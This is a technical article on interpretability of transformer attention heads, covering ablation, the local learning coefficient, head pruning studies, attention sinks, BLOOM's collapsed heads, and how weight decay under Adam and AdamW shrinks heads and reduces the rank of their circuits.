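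Nam and colleagues repeated the fit ten times for each model and task. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. On grammar tasks, fewer than 2 per cent were facilitating in all ten, and almost none were interfering in all ten. The labels were more consistent on mathematics tasks, where between 18 and 38 per cent of heads were always facilitating. Since the model was the same each time, the labels must vary because different sets of heads can do the task, and a head that looks harmful in one set may be harmless or useful in another.

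### The local learning coefficient

Ablation makes a large change to one component. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, instead describes what happens to the loss under small changes to many weights at once. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the volume of nearby weight settings that are almost as good as the trained one. If the trained weights are $w^*$ and we tolerate a rise in loss of up to $\epsilon$, this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches zero according to

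$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, where the logarithm drops out.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the LLC is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is ¼, so halving the tolerance still leaves 84 per cent of the volume. The second loss allows much more freedom because when either weight is zero, the other can change without affecting the loss. A low LLC means many nearby settings work about equally well, and in this sense the model is simpler.

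If a head's OV circuit is zero, its query and key weights can change without affecting the output, and this freedom lowers the model's local learning coefficient (LLC). A falling LLC with a steady loss could therefore mean that a head has stopped contributing. It could equally mean that the useful heads are becoming simpler, and a single number for the whole model can't distinguish the two. A refined version of the LLC varies only one head's weights.

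Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around $w^*$ by taking small training steps with added random noise, while a pull towards $w^*$ keeps them close. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

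where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. With a million examples and an average rise in loss of 0.001, for instance, the estimate is about 72.

Mathematicians have worked out the true value of this number for deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues estimated it accurately in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks the true value is unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. According to *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), neural networks also probably violate the assumptions behind existing proofs that this kind of sampling converges.

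The estimate also depends on settings such as the strength of the pull towards $w^*$. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often choose a $\beta$ other than the theoretical one because the sampler then behaves better. The method can fail on very small components. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a stable estimate for a whole MLP block but a negative one for a single dead unit, although a true LLC is always positive. LLC estimates are therefore most useful for comparing similar models, or stages of one training run, under the same settings.

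Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a two-layer language model into five stages at the points where the LLC levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later formed the heads that make up the induction mechanism. The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has not reached, but the estimates were stable and other random starting points gave similar stages. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied small networks learning modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They found that the LLC tracked the point at which the networks began to get unseen sums right. The LLC is a good guide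 to when something changed, but finding out which head changed, and whether it helped, still requires ablating heads at saved checkpoints.

### Changing how the model trains

Tests on a trained model can't show why a head formed. Two models could have identical final weights, and so give identical test results, even if training built a head in one because it lowered the loss, while the same head in the other was a by-product that happened to lower the loss by the same amount. Checkpoints would show the order of events, but a head that forms just as the loss falls may not have caused the fall. To learn why a head exists, we have to change a possible cause and train again.

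One test is to train a model without the head. If a one-headed model is compared with a two-headed one, both should have the same total number of parameters, as in Adhikari's comparison, since a smaller model may do worse just because it is smaller. Researchers can also hold a head's output at zero partway through training and then continue. The loss should return to its old level if other components had merely adapted to a leftover head, because they can readapt, but it should stay higher if the head does something they can't easily replace.

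Raising the weight decay late in training should make a useless head's weights shrink faster and a useful head's weights settle at a smaller size. Changing the decay from the start is harder to interpret because it affects everything else. In an image-recognition network, for example, Lau and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on squared weights was associated with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC).

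**Changing the training data** is the most direct test of a proposed function. If a head exists because it lowers the loss on repeated names, it should not form when the training text has no repeated names. The test is valid only if the change does not also remove something else that could have produced the head. For the sorting model, a natural choice is to vary the distance between neighbouring numbers.

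**Repeating a test over several random seeds** helps show whether a difference between two training conditions is just an accident of the starting point. A different seed gives the model different starting weights and often a different order of training examples. Recurrence across seeds can also be a sign that a weight is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, and found that the copies had similar useful weights but different interference weights. Recurrence is a less reliable sign of usefulness for whole heads, as the seed-stability results showed.

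The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that dropout had produced them. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout may still encourage backups where it is used, and testing that would require two models that differ only in dropout.

The table lists these tests. Its last column shows which of the four readings of a puzzling head a clear result from each test could distinguish.

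| Test | Spandrel | Vestigial head | Malfunctioning backup | Working mechanism | Tells apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head alone | Loss steady or lower | Loss steady | Loss almost steady | Loss rises | Working mechanism from the rest, if nothing is entangled with the head |
| Ablate it together with the main head | No extra cost | Little extra cost | Clear extra cost | Varies | Backup from spandrel |
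| Compare its direct effect before and after ablating the main head | No change | No change | Grows, but replaces the lost work badly | May change | Backup from vestigial head |
| Measure its helpfulness at checkpoints | Never clearly positive | Positive, then near zero | Positive only when the main head's work is missing | Positive and lasting | Vestigial head from spandrel |
| Track the whole model's LLC | No clear prediction | May fall as the head fades | No clear prediction | May change as the head forms | None by itself |
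| Hold its output at zero and continue training | Loss recovers | Loss recovers, even after entanglement | Loss recovers | Loss stays higher, unless another head takes over the job | Working mechanism from entangled vestigial head |
| Raise weight decay late in training | Persists if its cause does | Fades | Fades if idle | Settles at a smaller size | Working mechanism from vestigial head |
| Remove the cases it seems to help with from the training data | Still forms | Still forms if its earlier job remains | Still forms if the main head's work sometimes fails | Does not form | Working mechanism from spandrel |
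| Repeat over seeds | May recur | May recur | May recur | May recur | None by itself |

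## Redundant and inactive heads in large models

If ablating a head in a large model barely changes the output, the head may duplicate another head that still performs the same function, it may be idle on the inputs tested but active on others, or it may never do anything. A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, and the head is useless only in the last one.

| Head | What it writes | Evidence needed |
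|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Much the same as another head | Removing both costs more than the two separate removals added together |
| Idle on this input | Almost nothing here, more elsewhere | A small output here, and some other input on which removing it does harm |
| Never active | Almost nothing on any input | A small output on every kind of input |

It is hardest to show that a head is never active, because no test covers every input.

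### The pruning studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied a large English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, and a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The intact translation model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, which reads the English sentence, only eight changed the score significantly when removed, and four of those removals raised it. With 96 tests at the 1 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

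Most layers also worked with only their best head when every other layer kept all its heads. The clearest exception was the last layer in which the model's French decoder attends to the English sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from across the whole network, starting with those whose strength least affected the loss. They could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, and beyond that it dropped sharply. Many heads that could be removed individually therefore could not all be removed together. Either overlap between heads or many small contributions would explain this. If 88 heads each contributed 0.05 BLEU, removing any one would have little visible effect, but removing all of them would lose 4.4 points. Ablating particular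 heads jointly could distinguish between these explanations.

Removing each head had similar effects on a second set of texts, with a correlation above 0.5. But both sets tested translation, so a head that is unnecessary for that task might still matter for another. In a smaller translation model, all heads were about equally important after one or two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass, up to 40 per cent of heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90 per cent of its score. Some heads may have lost an earlier function by then or never acquired one.

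Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads while letting the model adapt. They attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in a trained English-to-Russian model and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates. Ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and four were enough to stay within 0.25 on film subtitles, which have shorter sentences. The heads removed last were those with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

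The other 38 heads may still have been functional before they were removed, because some functions moved to the remaining heads as the number of heads fell. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. This relearning happened over many training steps, whereas later heads can compensate within a single forward pass.

The spare heads may also have helped the model learn. Voita and colleagues pruned one model from 144 heads of all types to 26, which lowered its score from 29.6 to 28.90. A model they trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41. Starting with more heads may make it more likely that some of them learn a useful role, even if the finished model doesn't need the rest.

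### Heads that look like duplicates

In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) found several pairs of heads with nearly identical attention in DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens. They drew a map for each head, giving similar colours to patches with strong attention between them. Some heads blended neighbouring patches, and others picked out objects or their parts. A further group, which they call router heads, had maps that were uniform except for a few isolated patches.

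Two heads with matching attention maps attend to the same positions but can produce different outputs. For example, the copying and suppressing heads in the sorting model have similar QK circuits but opposite effects on the tokens they attend to. To show that two heads are duplicates, one would also have to compare their OV circuits or ablate the pair together.

Książek and colleagues also cut the larger DINOv2 model from 144 heads to as few as six. They left the weights of the surviving heads unchanged and retrained other parts of the network. The model classified 75.4 per cent of images correctly with six heads, compared with 82.1 per cent with 48. Six heads chosen at random gave 62.5 per cent, so much of the remaining performance didn't depend on which heads were kept. Once few heads were left, though, losing a single one could greatly reduce accuracy. In one model with 12 heads, removing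 one reduced accuracy by 53.6 per cent.

### Heads that are idle on a given input

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured idleness in 14 language models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They compared six scores:

| Score | A head counts as potentially inactive if |
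|---|---|
| First-token attention | it gives the first token a large share of its attention |
| Attention entropy | its attention is concentrated on few tokens |
| First-token value | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value | its value vectors are short on average |
| Last-token output | its output at the last position is short |
| Average output | its outputs are short on average |

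They also divided each score by the average for the heads in the same layer, giving 12 scores in all. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they set the output of every head whose score was past a chosen threshold to zero. They then checked how many heads they could zero out before accuracy fell by more than 1 per cent.

First-token attention, the measure that earlier studies relied on, identified 4.61 per cent of heads on average, compared with 12.18 per cent for the best of the other 11 scores for each model. Picking the best of 11 gives the alternatives some advantage, but it can hardly explain the gap in the OLMo 2 models. In one of them, first-token attention identified 2.14 per cent of heads, while the best alternative identified 20.60 per cent. Average output relative to the layer was the best score for eight of the 14 models.

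Measuring first-token attention misses many idle heads because a head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 10. Its output has a length of about 1. In a second head, every value vector has length 0.05, so its output can't be longer than 0.05. The measure flags the first head as idle, although the second head's output is far smaller.

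First-token attention is also an unstable measure across datasets. Flagging 15 per cent of the heads in one OLMo 2 model required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on a test of physical common sense. The thresholds for a head's average output relative to the layer were much closer, at 0.457 and 0.435.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads separately for each input, so their 12 per cent is the share of heads that were idle at any one time, not the share that could be permanently removed. The figure is also based on accuracy rather than loss, so it may miss small effects.

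*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. A researcher who tested it only on Wikipedia would conclude that it does nothing.

### Attention sinks

Softmax forces every head to attend to something, so in many language models an idle head attends to the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average.

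The sink's value vector is usually much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker, which serves as the sink. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head is in effect off unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

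Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a transformer with one layer, one head and one MLP. They trained it on sequences in which the next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions, and the head learned the copying. When the current character was not a trigger, the head attended to the first token and its output was close to zero.

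During training, attention to the first token and the shrinking of its value vector reinforced each other. A short value vector makes the token a better place for unneeded attention, and the more such attention it receives, the more harm a long value vector would do. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that allows all the attention weights to be zero, the attention sinks disappeared, so softmax was a cause of them, at least in this small model. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), sinks form without any weight decay, become more common with a moderate amount, and weaken or vanish when the decay is strong enough to hamper training.

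Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by limiting how much attention layers mix information between positions. After many layers or over a long text, this mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Heads that attend to a sink mix very little. To test this, the researchers changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they had removed the beginning marker. As their theory predicts, they also found stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

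One argument for the importance of attention sinks is that they are widespread even though nobody designed them. Gould and Lewontin criticized this kind of inference in biology, and sinks would be just as widespread if they were a by-product of softmax. An experiment that removes a marker the model always saw in training is better evidence, but the removal may disrupt the model in other ways. There is a good case that writing nothing is useful to a head, but it is less clear whether sinks formed because they limit mixing between tokens.

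*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which each head got an extra learnable option that competes with the tokens for attention. In some heads this option absorbed most of the spare attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. In those heads, the first token may do more than absorb spare attention, or the two outlets may work equally well, so that training didn't favor the new one.

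### The cost of a head that can't switch off

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when an idle head has to attend to ordinary tokens. The researchers took the attention that a head gave to its sink tokens and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the layers they tested, this did more damage than setting the head's whole output to zero.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse the same problem in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. One of $L$ tokens carries a signal, the others are pure noise, and the model has to reproduce the token with the signal. Its output is the average over $H$ heads:

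$$\hat y = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{h\ell}\,x_\ell$$

where $a_{h\ell}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to token $x_\ell$. Suppose there are four tokens and two heads. One head attends only to the right token, and the other, which has found no signal, spreads its attention evenly. On average, the right token then gets a weight of 0.625 and each wrong one 0.125. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the ideal weights of 1 and 0:

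$$0.375^2 + 3 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.19$$

Without the second head, the error would be zero. With ordinary softmax, a redundant head therefore keeps adding noise, however long training lasts.

Sagitova and colleagues compared this with a version of softmax that has an extra term in the denominator:

$$a_{h\ell} = \frac{v\,e^{s_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{\ell'} e^{s_{h\ell'}}}$$

Here $s_{h\ell}$ is the attention score, $b_h$ is a learned number for each head, and $v$ rescales the output to compensate for heads that are off. If all of a head's scores are low, its weights are close to zero. Scaling each head's output by a fixed amount doesn't solve the problem, because which heads should be off depends on the input. Another version, which normalises all the heads together, reached the lowest possible error when the signal had a limited number of forms and there were enough heads to cover them.

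The model has a single layer and no residual stream, and its heads pass tokens on unchanged. It therefore has no sink token with a short value vector, which real transformers can use to switch heads off. The analysis explains why switching heads off is useful, but it doesn't show that redundant heads in language models add noise. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant heads become harmless in solvable models of another task, regression from examples in the prompt.

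### Deleting heads that attend to the sink

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads that attend mostly to the first token can be safely deleted. They ranked the heads of several models by their attention to the first token on MMLU questions. Removing any one of the highest-ranked heads hardly affected MMLU accuracy. They then deleted many of these heads together, for all inputs and without retraining.

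Pruning Qwen3-4B by 12.5 per cent lowered its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only from 64.9 to 64.3 per cent. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, fell from 86.1 to 31.7 per cent. The damage varied between models, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93 per cent of its original GSM8K accuracy. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 25 per cent, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55, which is an increase of about 0.98 in the loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

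Attention to the first token was still a better guide to pruning than weight size. Qwen3-4B's GSM8K accuracy was 1.7 per cent after pruning by weight size and 18.8 per cent after pruning by a method that also uses activations. Sok and colleagues call the heads that attend to the sink dumping grounds for surplus attention. That description fits their behaviour on multiple-choice questions, but in Qwen3-4B some of them must contribute to written solutions. They may become active during a calculation. Small errors may also build up over a long answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

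### BLOOM's collapsed heads

Schallon (2026) argues in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* that such heads are damaged rather than redundant. Schallon, an independent researcher, examined four sizes of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model from 2022. Between 31 and 44 per cent of the heads had collapsed, which usually meant that they gave more than half of their attention to the first token. The collapsed heads were concentrated among the higher-numbered heads in each layer.

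Schallon blames ALiBi, BLOOM's method of encoding position, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Each head has its own slope. With 16 heads in a layer, numbered from 0 to 15, the slope of head $h$ is

$$m_h = 2^{-(h+1)/2}$$

ALiBi's formula gives the higher-numbered heads the gentlest slopes, although according to Schallon the collapsed heads are those with the steepest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 for head 0 and only 0.39 for head 15. The first token is the most distant, so only heads with gentle slopes can attend to it much from far away. ALiBi may therefore determine which heads can use the first token as a sink, without damaging them. It can't be the general cause of sinks, because they are at least as common in Llama models that don't use ALiBi.

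Schallon also tried to repair the collapsed heads in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters by giving them new random query, key and value weights, setting their output weights to zero, and training only those heads on a small collection of text. Schallon classed 242 of the model's 384 heads as healthy before the repair and 379 after it. Training the collapsed heads without new random weights did not move their attention away from the first token.

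The heads can evidently learn to attend elsewhere, but it is doubtful that this improved the model. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 separate prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76. A second version, trained on general web text, improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on unseen text of the same kind but also got worse on the separate prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning could produce the same pattern, and Schallon did not rule this out by reporting the perplexity of a model given the same training without new random weights. When Schallon also reset 14 healthy heads, training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70, so the gain was not specific to collapsed heads. The work is weak evidence that BLOOM lost useful capacity, since it has one author and covers repairs to only one model.

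Only three of the 384 heads in that model gave more than 95 per cent of their attention to the first token, Schallon's threshold for calling a head dead. These heads may never do anything, but Schallon classified them by their attention on a diagnostic prompt, without measuring their outputs or testing them on a wide range of text.

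## How weight decay acts on an attention head

A short calculation can make precise the idea that weight decay should remove a useless head. The way the optimizer combines weight decay with the gradients determines how far this idea holds and how fast the head's weights shrink.

### Why a surviving head should be helping

In the simplest version of weight decay, training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, $L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. At a minimum the slope of this total is zero in every direction, so the gradient of the loss must exactly balance the penalty:

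$$\nabla L(w) = -\lambda w$$

The same equation holds for the weights of a single head, $w_h$. If we shrink only those weights by a small fraction $s$, the loss changes by

$$L\big((1-s)\,w_h\big) - L(w_h) \approx -s\, w_h \cdot \nabla_h L = s\lambda\|w_h\|^2$$

This is positive unless the head's weights are all zero. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the squares of the head's weights add up to 40, shrinking the head by 1 per cent raises the loss by about 0.004. So a head that still has nonzero weights when training reaches a minimum is helping, at least at the margin, and the weights of a head that doesn't affect the loss must have shrunk to zero.

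The argument even covers a leftover head that adds 2 to a logit while a later component subtracts 2. Some way of shrinking the two together would leave the loss unchanged and reduce the penalty, so a model with such a pair can't be at a minimum. But the argument doesn't show that the model needed the head, since a model trained without it might have reached the same loss.

### Where the argument fails

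Language model training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. A typical run goes through its text about once and ends when the compute budget runs out, so a head's weights may still be shrinking when training stops.

Some models use QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length, so doubling $W_Q$ has no effect on where a head attends. Li (2026) points out in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that the gradient is then at right angles to the weights ($w \cdot \nabla L = 0$). At a minimum of the loss with weight decay, $w \cdot \nabla L$ would have to equal $-\lambda\|w\|^2$, which is impossible for nonzero weights. Decay keeps shrinking the query and key matrices without changing the attention pattern, so their size doesn't indicate whether the head is useful. Scaling the OV circuit, however, does change how much the head contributes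 relative to everything else in the residual stream.

Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, $\sqrt{v}$. In AdamW, the usual version with weight decay, a weight settles when its average gradient divided by $\sqrt{v}$ equals $-\lambda w$. Shrinking the weight then raises the loss at a rate of $\lambda\sqrt{v}\,w^2$, instead of $\lambda w^2$ as under plain gradient descent. If gradients are typically 0.0001 in size, a benefit 10,000 times smaller can maintain the weight. A head that survives AdamW may therefore reduce the loss only very slightly.

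### A penalty under Adam and decay under AdamW

Under plain gradient descent, adding an L2 penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that the two differ under Adam and introduces AdamW, which applies the decay separately so that Adam doesn't rescale it.

The difference is enormous for a weight that the loss ignores. If the penalty passes through Adam, the weight's entire gradient is $\lambda w$. Adam divides this by its typical size, which is also about $\lambda|w|$, so the weight moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however weak the penalty is. Under AdamW, the weight only loses a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its current value. Here is what happens to a weight of 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1:

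| Training rule | Shrinkage in one step | Steps to shrink by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with a penalty | 0.0003 | About 40 |
| AdamW | 0.0000006 | About 33,000 |

The first figure is higher if the weight recently had large gradients, because Adam's running average of squared gradients takes a while to decay. In general, a penalty inside Adam shrinks weights with large gradients relatively little, whereas AdamW shrinks all weights by the same fraction. This could matter for a head that helps only on rare inputs, because it may receive almost no gradient for long stretches. During those stretches, a penalty inside Adam could shrink the head's weights to almost nothing, while AdamW would shrink them very little.

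### How long a useless head survives

The 33,000 steps apply to each matrix separately. A head's output depends on the product of its value and output matrices. Because both shrink, the head's output falls by a factor of *e* in about 17,000 steps and to 1 per cent of its original size in about 77,000. A head that lost its use early in a long run should therefore have almost no output by the end.

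A head that loses its use late in training decays more slowly, because the learning rate usually falls during training and the rate of decay falls with it. At a tenth of the original learning rate, a useless head would still have 84 per cent of its output after 30,000 steps. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) recommends making $\lambda$ proportional to the learning rate, which kept the size of the weights steadier. With that change, decay at a tenth of the original learning rate would be 100 times slower instead of 10 times, and heads that lose their use late would last even longer.

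These figures assume that a useless head has a gradient of exactly zero. In practice, every batch of text gives it a slightly different random gradient, and Adam's rescaling turns even tiny gradients into full-sized steps. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where this noise and the decay balance. For a vector of $C$ weights under AdamW, they obtained

$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}$$

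With the settings above, each weight ends up with a typical size of about 0.039. Transformers often start training with weights of 0.02 to 0.03, so a head that learned nothing could finish with larger weights than it started with. The formula describes an idealised random walk. A real head with random weights would add noise to the residual stream, and training would counteract this, so its weights would probably be smaller. Still, the same analysis correctly predicted how fast the weights rotated in a GPT-2-sized model where Kosson and colleagues had normalised them.

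Under AdamW, a head whose weights have stopped shrinking isn't necessarily useful, so it helps to check the weights' direction too. If noise alone maintains a head's size, the noise gradually replaces what the head learned. After 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights would be about 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If a head keeps both its size and its direction for that long, gradients from the loss are very likely maintaining it.

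### Why decay lowers the rank of a head's circuits

Weight decay also shapes the heads that survive. Any matrix can be split into channels, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction. The strengths of these channels are the matrix's singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, and their sum is its nuclear norm, written $\|W\|_*$.

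A head's QK and OV circuits are both products of two matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied what happens when a penalty applies to both factors of a product $AB^\top$. Their starting point is a known inequality:

$$\|AB^\top\|_* \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big)$$

The two sides are equal if the factors are balanced, meaning $A^\top A = B^\top B$. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves the product alone, so at a minimum the penalty must already have settled on the cheapest way to divide the product between them, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this is the balanced one. It follows that $A$ and $B$ are a local minimum of

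$$L(AB^\top) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big)$$

exactly when they are balanced and their product $W$ is a local minimum of $L(W) + \lambda\|W\|_*$ among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. The researchers also prove that the two objectives converge exponentially fast under idealised continuous training, provided the weights stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training reaches a minimum.

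A single channel is enough to see why the rank falls. Suppose the ideal strength is $s$, the model supplies $ab$, and the total cost is $\frac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$. Balance makes $a$ and $b$ equal, so the penalty is just $\lambda$ times the strength. The best strength is then $s-\lambda$, or zero if $s$ is no larger than $\lambda$. If a single weight supplied the strength instead of a product, the best value would be $s/(1+\lambda)$, which never reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the results are:

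| Ideal strength | Learned by a product | Learned by a single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The two weakest channels vanish even though each would have lowered the loss. If every channel in a head is this weak, the whole head vanishes. Decay can therefore remove useful heads as well as useless ones, so a head's absence from a model trained with decay doesn't mean the head would have been useless.

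By the same theorem, splitting one OV circuit evenly between two heads does not increase the penalty, because the two heads together have twice as many channels, each at half the strength. But both heads need the full QK circuit to attend to the same tokens, so the penalty counts that circuit twice. Merging the heads would lower the penalty and leave the loss unchanged. Decay should therefore favour one head over two exact duplicates, although the merger may take a long time, because moving a little of the work from one head to the other barely reduces the penalty at first.

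### Rank in trained language models

To test the theory, Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. They used AdamW and varied the weight decay on the attention layers separately from that on the MLPs. They measured rank as the share of a matrix's singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of the total. Stronger attention decay lowered this share for both the QK and OV products. The same happened in a vision transformer.

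Attention decay had little effect on performance. With MLP decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 or 0.03. Changing the MLP decay had a larger effect. The channels that attention decay removed either did little to reduce the loss or served a function that the rest of the model could learn to perform.

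Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained with a weight decay of 0.1, has nearly balanced factors in most of its heads. This suggests that weight decay acted as a penalty on the nuclear norm in that model, but it doesn't suggest that weight decay removed much of the rank.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that weight decay may not remove much at the usual strength. In a model with about a billion parameters from the OLMo 2 family, a decay of 0.1 left both the QK and OV products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK product but left the OV product nearly full. In models based on Llama 2, the rank of the OV product held steady up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance. Decay thus simplifies where heads attend at strengths well below those that simplify what they write. Gradient noise may be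 one reason so many channels survive, since it keeps adding small random amounts to all of them.

The same experiments make it harder to use the loss to decide what is functional. When Han and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 model for a long time, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased its loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621. Yet the model with the higher loss did better after further training on reasoning tasks. Some structures may matter little for predicting the original text but more for what a model can learn next. Han and colleagues suggest that lower-rank attention contributes to this benefit, but they didn't test that separately.

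The theorem assumes that the loss depends only on the product of the two factors, and QK-Norm breaks this assumption by rescaling queries and keys separately. Li trained two-layer models with QK-Norm on modular addition, using a different kind of decay that shrinks weak channels proportionally more than strong ones, so the weak ones disappear first. When trained on 40 per cent of the possible sums, these models got more than 95 per cent of unseen sums right within 3,000 steps, while models with ordinary decay stayed below 50 per cent. A measure of the rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay. Ordinary decay also worked when it was strong and the model had more data. Li's draft is preliminary and doesn't report how much the results varied between seeds.

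### Steadier heads across seeds

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* finds that weight decay makes heads more alike across seeds. The researchers tested 13 model designs, training each with both Adam and AdamW. Twelve of the designs have two, four or eight layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and with or without MLPs. The other is GPT-2 Small. The researchers used 50 seeds per optimizer for each smaller design and five per optimizer for GPT-2 Small.

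A head's stability score is based on comparing its attention weights on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of each other model. The score is the highest average cosine similarity found in each model, averaged over all the other models. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth.

AdamW made heads clearly more stable in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without MLPs. The gains were small in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity hardly changed, so models can predict text about equally well whether or not their heads resemble those of other runs. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation was negative in all 18 set-ups with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

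The Adam models had no weight decay and the AdamW models had a decay of 0.1, so the comparison shows the effect of having some decay. It doesn't show how a penalty inside Adam would compare or how much decay is needed. For GPT-2 Small, the learning rate also differed, at 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW. Decay also affects how fast weight vectors rotate during training, which could make heads more alike without removing anything useless.

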